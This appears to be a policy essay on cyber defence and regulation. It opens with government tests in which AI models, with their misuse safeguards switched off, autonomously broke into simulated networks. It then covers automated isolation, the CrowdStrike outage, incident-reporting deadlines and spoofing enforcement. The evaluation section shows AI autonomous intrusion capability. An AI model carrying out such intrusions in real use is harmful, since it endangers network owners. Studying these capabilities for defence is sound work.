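The models have improved quickly in AISI's own tests. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with a security firm's help. It followed many recommended practices and had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help. The Zero Energy times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

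| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs | Median time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Weakly defended | 3 of 10 | Not given | $2,500–$12,500 per attempt (MalwareTech's estimate) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 (median) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 (median) |

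The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. On a real network, a working alarm system would have hours to catch even a run that fast.

The low price is therefore more worrying than the speed. At the median cost, an attacker could start about 60 runs at once for $10,000, whereas a security team might struggle to investigate five intrusions in a night. In a September essay, MalwareTech argued that an attacker could hire several people for the price of one successful AI intrusion. The December results have made that comparison out of date, but not the essay's advice on defence.

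### Isolation, passwords and separated networks

MalwareTech recommends fixed rules for alarms that are rarely false. If software detects an attempt to steal stored passwords, it should immediately disconnect the computer from the company's network and the internet, and lock the accounts involved. Most security products for office computers can already do this. MalwareTech favors this approach because a firm can always reconnect a computer but can't undo a ransomware attack on its network.

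Locking the accounts is as important as isolating the computer. An intruder who has copied a password can log in elsewhere, so a team that cleans the first machine but leaves the password working may have to chase the same intruder through the network. Organisations often hesitate to change passwords because some service might stop working. They can prepare by making sure they can replace any password on command.

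How certain an alarm must be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *H* the harm that isolation would prevent and *c* the cost of isolating a machine needlessly. Automatic isolation is worthwhile if

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *H*)

Suppose an intrusion would cost a hospital $2 million. Needlessly disconnecting an office laptop would cost $200 in lost work, so the hospital should isolate the laptop even if the chance of an intrusion is only 0.01%. Needlessly disconnecting the server that holds patients' records would cost $500,000, so the chance would have to exceed 20%. The hospital might reasonably automate the first decision and keep someone on call for the second.

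David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, is more cautious about letting AI agents choose the response. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his argument that a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a failed defensive action can break the system it was meant to protect. Software also gets a clear signal when an attack succeeds, but often gets none when a defence does. The NCSC suggests judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. A fixed rule that isolates one laptop does well on all five, while an agent that rewrites a company's firewall rules does badly on most. Chismon regards making such agents safe enough as an unsolved problem, although the NCSC plans to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in national infrastructure.

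Isolation also depends on detecting the intruder. In 2026 a US government team broke into two critical infrastructure organisations as a test and gained control of the central account management system at both. Only one had detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

Dividing a network into sections limits an intrusion even if nobody notices it. Most office computers do not need to connect directly to one another, so a firm can block those connections and give each machine a different administrator password. If a firm divides 3,000 computers into 30 sections of 100, a worm that cannot cross between sections infects at most 100 computers, however fast it spreads. A broker's credit limit similarly caps the loss at any trading speed. The work is tedious, though, and every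 connection the business needs between sections is a possible route for an intruder.

Automatic updates remove the weakness itself, and they have become more urgent because attackers now exploit newly published flaws so quickly. For flaws with a published working demonstration, 88% of the exploitation that CrowdStrike observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the demonstration's release. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that, after the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours. A firm that tests updates for a week first cannot install them that quickly.

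### The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Automatic updates can also spread a mistake faster than an intruder could. CrowdStrike's software regularly downloads new instructions for recognising attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a file that made the software look for a 21st piece of information when it had only 20. This crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's program for checking such files had an error that let this one through.

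The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, many times the number WannaCry locked. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, not counting Microsoft.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already installed it. The update also prevented automatic repair on many of them, because they crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction. Staff could still reverse the error, but only by repairing those computers one by one. After six days, CrowdStrike said that about 97% of its software on Windows computers was running again.

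CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once because protection against a new attack is most useful immediately. Customers could delay new versions of the main program, but not files like this one. The company has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over them. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed, and the company could then have cancelled the rest of the release.

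An hour's delay would make an update useless against a worm like Slammer, but it matters little against attackers who need a day or two to exploit a new flaw. Most updates are for these slower threats. A supplier could therefore release updates in stages by default and keep immediate release for a worm that is already spreading. NotPetya is another reason for staging, because the attackers used a trusted supplier's update system to reach their first victims.

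### The FBI warrant of April 2021

Courts cannot act within a breakout time, but they can help when an intrusion leaves something dangerous behind. On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released fixes for flaws that hackers were already exploiting in Exchange, its email server software. The hackers had left small malicious files on many servers so that they could return later. Installing the fixes closed the original way in but did not remove those files.

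Many owners removed the files themselves, but hundreds of American servers still had them in April. On 9 April a federal judge in Houston authorised the FBI to copy and then delete the files without asking the owners first. The Justice Department announced the operation four days later. The FBI did not install Microsoft's fixes or look for other malicious software, so the owners still had to do both.

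The judge gave approval 38 days after Microsoft's announcement, far too late to prevent the break-ins or any early theft of email. But the FBI still closed a way back in with every file it deleted. The owners had had five weeks to act, but many probably did not know they had a problem.

A 2016 rule change had made this possible. Previously, a judge could approve such searches only within one court district, with few exceptions. Now one judge can authorise a search of hacked computers spread over five or more districts. Without the change, the FBI might have had to apply separately to courts across the country.

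Some lawyers objected that the government had entered private computers without the owners' knowledge. The FBI tried to notify the owners only afterwards, and a faulty command could have damaged a working email server. The warrant limited this risk by naming the files and allowing the FBI only to copy and delete them. Permission to repair the servers as well would have protected the owners better against another break-in, but it would also have exposed them to the kind of error CrowdStrike made three years later.

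## Deadlines for reporting cyber incidents

A company that has just found an intruder in its network has information that could protect the intruder's next target. Many governments now require companies to report such information within hours or days. Even the shortest deadline is too long for a report to help stop an intruder who crosses a network in half an hour. Reports are therefore more useful for protecting other companies and repairing the damage than for stopping the attack.

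### The main duties

The broadest American law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022, covers sectors such as energy, water and health care (U.S. Code, *Title 6—Domestic Security*). It will require companies to report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but this duty has not yet taken effect. Banks already report under *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2021), and the SEC (2023) requires listed companies to inform investors. The European Union's NIS2 directive (2022) sets deadlines for essential services, and two other EU laws cover financial firms (DORA) and personal data (GDPR).

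| Rule | What starts the clock | First deadline | Who receives the report | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CIRCIA, incidents | Reasonable belief that a serious incident has occurred | 72 hours | CISA | Updates until the company reports that the incident is over |
| US: CIRCIA, ransoms | Paying the ransom | 24 hours | CISA | Updates, as above |
| US: banks | The bank determines that a serious incident has occurred | 36 hours | The bank's main federal regulator | Guidance or help, if needed |
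| US: SEC | The company decides that the incident is material | 4 business days | The public | An amendment when missing facts arrive |
| EU: NIS2 | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours | National response team or regulator | Fuller report at 72 hours, final report a month later |
| EU: DORA | Classifying an incident as major | 4 hours, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it | Financial regulator | Second report within 72 hours of the first, final report a month later |
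| EU: GDPR | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours | Data protection authority | Notice to the people affected, if the risk to them is high |
| India (2022) | Noticing an incident or hearing of it | 6 hours | CERT-In, the national response team | CERT-In can demand information or action |
| China (2025) | Discovering a fairly serious incident | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Sector regulator and police, or the provincial internet regulator | Full report within 30 days of resolving the incident |

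When a reporting deadline starts running can matter more than how many hours it allows. Suppose a bank notices strange activity at 9 a.m. on Monday but takes until 9 a.m. on Thursday to determine that the incident is serious. It then has until 9 p.m. on Friday to tell its American regulator. In India, the bank would have to report by 3 p.m. on the same Monday if the activity was on CERT-In's list of incidents.

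The American bank regulators first proposed that the reporting period begin when a bank believed "in good faith" that a serious incident had occurred. Commenters wanted a more objective standard, so under the final rule the period begins when the bank determines that such an incident has occurred. This should reduce false alarms, but it also lets a bank put off its deadline by investigating for longer. The SEC's rule has the same weakness. The SEC tried to limit it by requiring companies to decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

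In CIRCIA, Congress set a 72-hour deadline for reporting cyber incidents and barred CISA from requiring reports any sooner. If intruders become even faster, the agency cannot shorten the deadline without a new law.

### An intrusion reported on the last permitted day

Suppose CIRCIA is in force and a criminal group breaks into a water company. The group attacks another company in the same way every morning at 9 until it has attacked 30.

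| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 June, 9 a.m. | The group breaks into the water company |
| Monday 1 June, 10 a.m. | It has spread through the whole network |
| Friday 5 June, 5 p.m. | Staff notice something wrong |
| Saturday 6 June, 5 p.m. | They conclude that a serious incident has occurred, which starts the clock |
| Tuesday 9 June, 5 p.m. | The company reports to CISA at the last permitted moment |
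| Wednesday 10 June, 5 p.m. | CISA's 24 hours to share the report with other agencies run out, and it warns other companies |

The law sets no fixed deadline for the warning to companies, so the last step is an assumption, and a fairly hopeful one.

By Wednesday evening the group has attacked ten companies. The spread inside the water company ended nine days earlier, so the report cannot limit it, but it may bring the company help with removing the intruder and rebuilding. The other nine victims may not know they have an intruder. If the warning describes what to look for, some of them can still remove the group before it steals data or locks files. The 20 companies the group has not yet reached can gain the most, because they can close the way in if they read the warning and act on it overnight.

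A 24-hour deadline would bring the warning forward to Monday 8 June, in time to protect 22 companies instead of 20. If the deadline had stayed at 72 hours but the water company had noticed the intruder on the first afternoon, the warning would have gone out on 6 June, in time to protect 24. In this example, faster detection therefore helps more than a much stricter deadline.

The result depends on the group attacking its targets one by one. If it attacked all 30 on the first morning, no deadline could prevent any of the break-ins, and the warning would help only companies where the group had not yet finished. AI agents make this more likely because they reduce the work needed to attack many companies at once.

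### What a report is for

The most urgent purpose of reporting an incident is to get help to the company. A company that wants help will usually ask for it without a legal deadline, so a duty on the authority to respond is more useful here than a duty on the company to report. The European Union's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations* requires the authority to respond to an early warning within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, on request, guidance. The American bank regulators can arrange technical support through the Treasury. This help will not arrive within a breakout time, but it can still be useful on the second or third day of a long recovery, such as the ten days Maersk took to rebuild after NotPetya.

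CIRCIA's 24-hour deadline for reporting ransom payments can sometimes help the authorities recover the money before criminals move it out of reach. The report must include the amount and the payment instructions, such as the address of a cryptocurrency account. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the eastern United States, paid criminals about 75 bitcoin. The company had contacted the FBI, which traced the money through public records and seized about 64 bitcoin a month later. The FBI was lucky that the criminals had left so much of the money in an account that agents could open.

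Warning other companies requires technical detail as well as speed. Under the U.S. Code, CISA must immediately review each report for links to a continuing threat and, if it finds one, rapidly send out anonymised signs of the attack and advice on defence. Deadlines of 24 to 72 hours suit this purpose reasonably well if a campaign lasts weeks. An SEC filing is public but much less useful to other companies' security teams, because it covers the incident's nature, scope, timing and effect on the business and need not explain how the intruder got in. A GDPR report goes to an authority whose main concern is the people whose data leaked.

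Studying patterns across many incidents takes longer and depends more on complete reports than on early ones. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, receives anonymised summaries from member states every three months. A final report after a month is early enough for these summaries and is likely to be more accurate than anything a company could write on the first day.

Holding a company to account takes even longer, and a deadline helps with this mainly by creating a record before memories fade and evidence disappears. CIRCIA also requires companies to preserve relevant data they might otherwise delete.

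Accountability can interfere with the other purposes, since a company that expects a fine has reason to reveal as little as possible. CIRCIA largely separates accountability from those purposes. Regulators generally may not act against a company using information they have only because the company reported it to CISA, and the public cannot obtain the reports through freedom of information requests. A company that fails to report gets less protection. CISA can ask it for information, issue a subpoena if it has not answered adequately after 72 hours, and have the Attorney General take it to court. CISA may also give regulators or prosecutors the information it obtains by subpoena. The arrangement resembles the division between accident investigators and regulators in American aviation.

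### Whether reports have led to useful warnings

Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, said in November 2026 that "one organization's detection is another's protection", according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). He added that incident reports let the agency identify new campaigns and warn potential targets. This is plausible, but it is the agency's description of its own work, not a measurement.

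The best-known success began with a voluntary disclosure. On 8 December 2020 the security firm FireEye announced that hackers had stolen some of its tools. It then traced the break-in to a tampered update of Orion, SolarWinds's network management program, and published the details on 13 December. That night CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion. About 18,000 customers had installed the update, but the hackers had used it to break further into only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, so the other customers could close the hole before anyone used it against them.

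FireEye's warning came about nine months too late for the hackers' main targets, because the tampered updates had started going out in March. As with the 30 companies in the example, how much each victim benefited depended on how far the intruder had got with that victim, not on how quickly the first one reported.

CISA also warns organisations when ransomware gangs have broken into their systems but have not yet locked any files. It sent more than 1,200 such warnings in 2023. These were based on tips from security researchers and companies that monitor the gangs, so they show that timely warnings are possible, but not that compulsory reporting produces them. There is still little public evidence that compulsory reports have helped other companies avoid attacks.

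CISA could receive more reports than it can promptly review. In 2024 it expected its rule to produce more than 200,000 reports by 2033, and the law requires it to review each one immediately. In September 2026 the agency was still trying to fill hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). If a report sits unread for three days, the response is delayed as much as if the company's deadline had been six days instead of three.

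### Four and a half years of rule-making

Congress passed CIRCIA after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised fears of more. The President signed it on 15 March 2022. The law gave CISA two years to propose a detailed rule and another 18 months to complete it.

CISA published its proposal in April 2024, a few weeks late, and then missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. As of July 2026, it expected to finish in September. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. Mascellino reports that the review was still pending on 10 November, almost 56 months after the law was signed. Until the rule takes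 effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

Congress had already set the 72-hour deadline, so that can't explain the delay. CISA had to decide which companies to cover and which incidents were serious enough to report. Its proposal would have covered about 316,000 organisations. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope, less work and closer alignment with other federal rules. In October 2026 the law firm Wiley still listed these issues as open in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, because the government had not released the final text.

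Other authorities moved much faster. The American bank regulators proposed their rule in January 2021, and banks had to comply from May 2022, less than 16 months later. India issued its six-hour rule in April 2022, six weeks after CIRCIA became law, and put it into effect for most organisations two months later. Neither comparison is entirely fair. The bank regulators already supervised every bank their rule covered, while CISA had to decide which organisations to cover across many industries. India's speed also had a drawback. Its list of reportable incidents includes targeted scanning of critical networks, which happens so often that a conscientious operator could spend a lot of time reporting attempts that did no harm.

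But CISA did not need to settle every question before collecting its first report. Congress could have applied the duty at once to a short list of organisations, such as the largest power companies, pipelines and hospitals, while the agency consulted everyone else. Instead, Congress left the starting date to the final rule. The three-day deadline has therefore had no effect for more than four years, while intruders have become much faster.

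### Duplicate reports and diverted staff

Companies complain most about having to report the same incident several times. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* says an incident at an American utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force, run by 22 agencies. Starks (2026) writes in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that federal contractors will soon face another requirement, to report breaches within 72 hours.

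Under CIRCIA, a company that must send substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar time will not have to report again to CISA, once the two agencies have agreed to share reports. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). How much duplication this exemption removes will depend on how many agencies sign agreements with CISA.

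In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that companies submit reports under NIS2, DORA, GDPR and some other laws through a single entry point run by ENISA, which would pass them to the right authorities. The EU already has a narrower version. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents affecting their digital products through one platform, which sends the reports to both the national response team and ENISA, as a table by Taylor Wessing shows.

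A single reporting website would reduce data entry, but companies would still have to work out what each law requires and when. A European bank that loses customer data may have to file one report within four hours of classifying the incident and another, about different facts, within 72 hours of learning of the breach. Common definitions and deadlines would save the bank more work than a common website, though they are harder to negotiate. A central collection of reports would also attract intruders, because it would contain descriptions of many companies' weaknesses. Hackers already got into some of CISA's own systems in January 2024.

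Reporting can also take people away from the emergency. Four of the 35 commenters on the bank rule opposed it, arguing that it would duplicate existing duties or hamper the response. The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110* states that reporting should not divert resources from handling the incident. CIRCIA lets a law firm, an insurer or a security company file the report, but someone on the response team still has to tell them what happened.

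Early reports often contain few facts, some of which turn out to be wrong. Reporting in stages addresses both this problem and the burden on staff. NIS2's 24-hour warning mainly has to indicate whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether other countries might be affected, which an informed person could write in a few minutes. The *Harmonised notification process* from Luxembourg's regulator, ILR, allows a company to send this warning before it knows the impact, even if the incident might prove insignificant. The severity assessment and technical details can wait until 72 hours, and the full account for another month. CIRCIA also provides for updates, but its first report already covers the systems affected, the weaknesses exploited and the defences in place, to the extent that the company knows them. A short notice on the first day would get a warning started sooner and demand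 less of the staff handling the incident, but Congress barred CISA from requiring anything before 72 hours.

Commenters also warned the SEC that an early public filing could alert an intruder whom the company was still trying to remove and draw other attackers to the same weakness. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures* raises the same concern about incidents that a company has not yet contained. The SEC responded to the commenters by asking for less detail and allowing a delay if the Attorney General finds a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Ordinary criminal intrusions will rarely qualify for this delay.

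Criminals have already tried to exploit the disclosure deadline. In November 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack. The complaint had no legal basis, because the rule had taken effect in September but companies did not have to meet its disclosure deadline until 18 December. Such a deadline can still add to the pressure on a victim to pay, and a confidential report to CISA avoids this. Investors have a fair claim to know about a serious loss, and prompt disclosure leaves insiders less time to trade on the news, but neither reason requires publication while the intruder still has access to the company's systems.

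### Sharing threat data automatically

Companies can also share signs of an attack without writing a report. Suppose one company's security software identifies the internet address from which an intruder is controlling its computers. The software sends that address, in a standard format, to a shared database. Within minutes, other companies' firewalls download the address and block it. Nobody has to decide first how serious the incident is or who must be told.

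In the water company example, staff noticed the intruder on Friday evening. If their software had shared the intruder's address then, 25 companies could have blocked it before they were attacked, whereas the legal deadline left time to warn 20. But automatic sharing can't help until a person or program recognises the attack, so it would have made no difference during the first four days.

Intruders can easily change addresses, so much of this data becomes useless within days or hours. Mistakes also spread as quickly as good information. Many innocent websites may share an address with a malicious one, and a firewall that automatically blocks that address will cut off all of them. Firms therefore have to consider the harm from false alarms, as they do when software isolates a computer. Quality has been a problem. CISA has run a free exchange of this kind since 2016, but its parent department's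 inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through it fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022.

Companies also worry about lawsuits over what they share. A 2015 American law protects them from liability if they follow its rules, but it lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. Congress has since kept it going with temporary extensions, the latest of which runs out on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protection to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). On 7 December the White House told regulators to review their policies immediately and find ways to encourage voluntary sharing (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Company lawyers are likely to care more about whether Congress renews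 the protection than about encouragement from regulators.

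## Penalties that arrive months or years later

A late penalty can govern a fast act only by influencing the slower decisions behind it. The prospect of a fine cannot change what a trading program does in its next second, but it can influence the people who write the program, test it and decide to run it. They work over weeks or months, so they have time to consider what a court might do to them later.

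### When a delayed penalty outweighs the gain

Suppose someone expects to gain *g* from breaking a rule and sees a probability *p* of having to pay a penalty *F* after *t* years. If that person discounts future money at a rate *r* per year, the penalty deters when

*p* × *F* / (1 + *r*)^*t* > *g*

Suppose a trading firm could make $1 million by running a manipulative program. It estimates a 20% chance of paying a $10 million penalty in five years, and it discounts at 10% a year. The expected penalty is worth about $1.24 million today, so the firm is better off not running the program. If the case would take ten years, the expected penalty is worth about $770,000 today, so the firm is better off running it.

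Delay matters less in this formula than the chance of being caught. Finishing the case in one year instead of five would raise the expected penalty by 46%, while catching twice as many offenders would double it.

The formula assumes that the offender can pay. If the offender will have only *A* in assets when the penalty arrives, the condition becomes

*p* × min(*F*, *A*) / (1 + *r*)^*t* > *g*

| Assets after five years | Penalty | Chance of paying | Expected penalty today | Deters a $1 million gain? |
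|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | 20% | $1.24 million | Yes |
| $4 million | $10 million | 20% | $0.50 million | No |
| $4 million | $100 million | 20% | $0.50 million | No |
| $4 million | $10 million | 45% | $1.12 million | Yes |

An offender that cannot pay for the harm it causes is judgment-proof, and a larger financial penalty does not deter it any further. The threat of prison can still deter a person without money, but courts cannot imprison a company.

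Delay also gives offenders time to spend or hide their assets. The SEC's 2012 rule on market records (Federal Register, 2012) describes schemes whose organisers try to move the profits beyond the reach of American law as soon as the trades settle, which now takes only a day. A court order that freezes the account in time preserves *A*, even if the penalty takes years. Enforcers therefore have good reason to seek freezes quickly, even when the rest of their work is slow.

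### Becker's case for rare but heavy penalties

The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning behind such formulas in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. A greater chance of conviction or a heavier punishment should then reduce the number of offences.

Becker also assumed that deterrence costs money, so society should minimise the sum of the harm from offences and the cost of catching, convicting and punishing offenders, rather than try to prevent every offence. Fines cost society little because they mostly move money from the offender to the state, while prisons use up resources and catching more people takes more investigators.

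An enforcer can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining each one more. If an offence does $1 million of harm and the enforcer catches one offender in five, a $5 million fine makes the expected payment equal to the harm. If it catches one in a hundred, the fine has to be $100 million.

This conclusion is attractive for a slow regulator with few staff, but few firms could pay fines that large, and courts might refuse to impose them for an offence of that size. The argument also holds only if offenders estimate their chances reasonably well, which Knight Capital did not. As Becker recognised, it is also weaker for offenders who enjoy risk, because they respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment.

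### Liability compared with regulation

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four considerations for deciding when society should rely on making people pay for harm afterwards and when it should impose safety rules in advance.

A firm often understands its own risks and the cost of precautions better than a regulator does. Liability lets the firm choose its precautions, whereas a regulator may require useless ones or miss necessary ones. Liability also tends to have lower administrative costs, because courts act only when harm occurs, while a regulator has to check every firm.

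The other two considerations favour regulation. A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. So does a firm that expects to escape a lawsuit, perhaps because each victim loses too little to sue or nobody can prove who caused the harm.

Shavell's analysis suggests using both liability and regulation for fast trading software. Brokers know their programs far better than the SEC does, and inspecting every program would be expensive, which favors liability. There is also a case for regulation, because a fault can cost more than the broker owns and the losses may be spread over thousands of investors. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), the regulator cannot tell which firms are especially dangerous, so it sets one minimum standard for all. That standard can be lower than it would be without liability, because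 the threat of lawsuits gives the more dangerous firms a reason to exceed it.

The market access rule works somewhat like this, since it requires every broker to have limits but lets each choose its own. If the threat of liability turns out to be weak, only a lenient minimum remains.

Shavell examined that weakness in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a firm's software has a 2% chance of causing a $50 million accident, and a $300,000 test would halve that chance. The test is worth buying because it reduces the expected harm by $500,000. If firms must pay for any accident they cause, a firm with $50 million in assets will buy the test. A firm with $10 million can lose only $10 million, so the test reduces its expected loss by $100,000, and it will skip it. Under this rule, no firm with less than $30 million has a financial reason to test.

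A negligence rule, under which the firm pays only if it skipped the test, works better. Testing then removes the firm's whole liability instead of half of it, so any firm with more than $15 million should test. But a court has to know which precautions were reasonable, so the problem of knowledge remains.

Shavell showed that firms unable to pay for all the harm they might cause take on too much risky activity and have less reason to buy insurance, since it would partly cover losses they would never have to pay. Governments can respond by requiring insurance or a minimum amount of capital. Insurance helps most if the insurer checks the firm's precautions and charges careless firms more.

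### Whether swift punishment deters more

Cesare Beccaria argued in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that prompt punishment works better because people connect it more firmly with the crime. Modern criminology supports this less than one might expect.

Nagin and Pogarsky (2001), in *Integrating Celerity, Impulsivity, and Extralegal Sanction Threats into a Model of General Deterrence*, asked university students whether they would drive home drunk in an imagined situation. They varied the chance of punishment, its severity and the delay before it began. Students were less willing to drive when punishment was more likely. Severity had a weaker effect, and delay had no clear effect. The answers were hypothetical, but the design separates the effect of delay from that of certainty.

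Programmes for real offenders usually change the speed and certainty of punishment together. Hawaii's HOPE programme gave people on probation a short jail stay soon after each failed drug test or missed appointment. In *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (2009), Hawken and Kleiman found that participants were 55% less likely than other probationers to be arrested for a new crime within a year. Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues then tested the approach on about 1,500 people in four other states. Their *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016) reports no significant overall reduction in arrests.

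A South Dakota programme had more success. It required people with alcohol-related offences to take two breath tests a day and jailed them briefly if they failed. Kilmer, Nicosia and colleagues (2013), in *Efficacy of Frequent Monitoring With Swift, Certain, and Modest Sanctions for Violations*, estimated that the programme reduced repeat arrests for drunk driving by 12%. Frequent testing made detection almost certain, so the speed of the punishment may not explain much of the reduction.

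None of these studies concerns trading firms. Companies plan further ahead than someone deciding whether to drive home from a bar, so delay alone should weaken deterrence even less for them. But a quick penalty can also stop an offender who would otherwise continue for years.

### Navinder Sarao and the flash crash

Navinder Sarao traded E-mini futures from his parents' house in west London. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he admitted that from at least January 2009 to at least April 2014, he used an automated program and other techniques to place thousands of orders that he intended to cancel rather than trade, a practice called spoofing.

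Suppose a spoofer wants to buy 100 E-mini contracts cheaply and places orders to sell thousands of contracts slightly above the market price. Other traders see the apparent supply, expect the price to fall and lower their prices. The spoofer buys 100 contracts a quarter of an index point cheaper, cancels the sell orders and sells the contracts when the price recovers. A quarter point is worth $12.50 per contract, so the round earns $1,250. Sarao made at least $12.8 million, the equivalent of more than 10,000 such rounds.

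American prosecutors filed a complaint in February 2015, and British police arrested Sarao that April, almost five years after the flash crash of 6 May 2010. A grand jury indicted him on 22 counts. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing.

On 28 January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced the trader blamed for the 2010 flash crash to the four months he had already spent in a London jail and a year of home confinement. The charges had carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison (Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020), but prosecutors asked for leniency because of his "extraordinary cooperation". Lawyers criticised the home confinement as unenforceable outside the United States (The National's *British flash crash trader sentenced to home incarceration for one year*).

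The authorities also had trouble collecting money. In 2016 the CFTC obtained an order requiring Sarao to give up about $12.9 million and pay a $25.7 million penalty. But Bloomberg reported in 2017 that most of his fortune had disappeared into dubious investments. A preliminary forfeiture order in December 2023 covered $570,557, less than 5% of his admitted gains, though the authorities may have recovered other money.

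How much Sarao's orders contributed to the crash is disputed. The CFTC's 2015 complaint alleged that his program put nearly $200 million of selling pressure on the E-mini for more than two hours that day. He switched it off at about 2:40 p.m., shortly before the steepest part of the fall. The government's experts argued that large imbalances between buy and sell orders affect later prices, even when the orders are some distance from the current price.

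Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, tested this with records of every change in the E-mini's visible orders, timed to the millisecond. They found a large surplus of sell orders away from the market price in the hour before the crash, which is consistent with spoofing. But on the days they studied, such imbalances had little or no relationship with later prices, and any effects were tiny. They concluded that nervous markets and the mutual fund's sale of 75,000 contracts were enough to explain the crash, and that Sarao could not have foreseen it even if his orders helped cause it.

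The evidence does not rule out every way that Sarao's orders could have contributed to the 2010 flash crash. Some trading programs may have left the market in reaction to his orders far from the market price, and nobody outside the firms knows how those programs worked. But Sarao spoofed for more than five years and the market collapsed like this only once, so his orders were probably a minor contributor at most.

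The court could convict him without deciding whether he had caused the crash, because neither offence required proof of that. To set a fine on Becker's principle, the court would have had to decide, since the harm he did could have been anything from a few million dollars to a large part of that afternoon's losses.

### Whether prosecutions reduced spoofing

Sarao had little reason to expect punishment when he started. Congress did not ban spoofing by name in futures markets until the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the ban took effect in 2011. A jury first convicted someone under the ban in November 2015 (Morgan Lewis, *What Does the New Era of Trading Enforcement Mean For You?*, 2015). For most of Sarao's career *p* was close to zero, so the expected penalty was too, even with a maximum sentence of 380 years.

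The Flash Crash trader's arrest raised the risk for other spoofers. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reports that he showed investigators videos he had made of his trading and taught them to recognise spoofing. The government then reprogrammed its detection software and charged more than a dozen other people. His cooperation probably deterred more spoofing than a long prison sentence would have.

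Mondaq's *Spoofing Under US and UK Law* counts 15 criminal cases against 20 people since the ban took effect, with 16 of the 20 charged in or after 2018. It also counts 61 civil actions by the CFTC. These figures show more enforcement, but not whether spoofing declined, because cases can rise when prosecutors look harder.

Other evidence suggests that traders were slow to learn of the threat, which could not deter anyone who didn't know the rule. JPMorgan agreed in 2020 to pay $920 million over spoofing by its traders that had continued until 2016, five years after the ban. In January 2019, Willkie's *To Spoof or Not to Spoof* still described some market participants as apparently unaware that spoofing was illegal.

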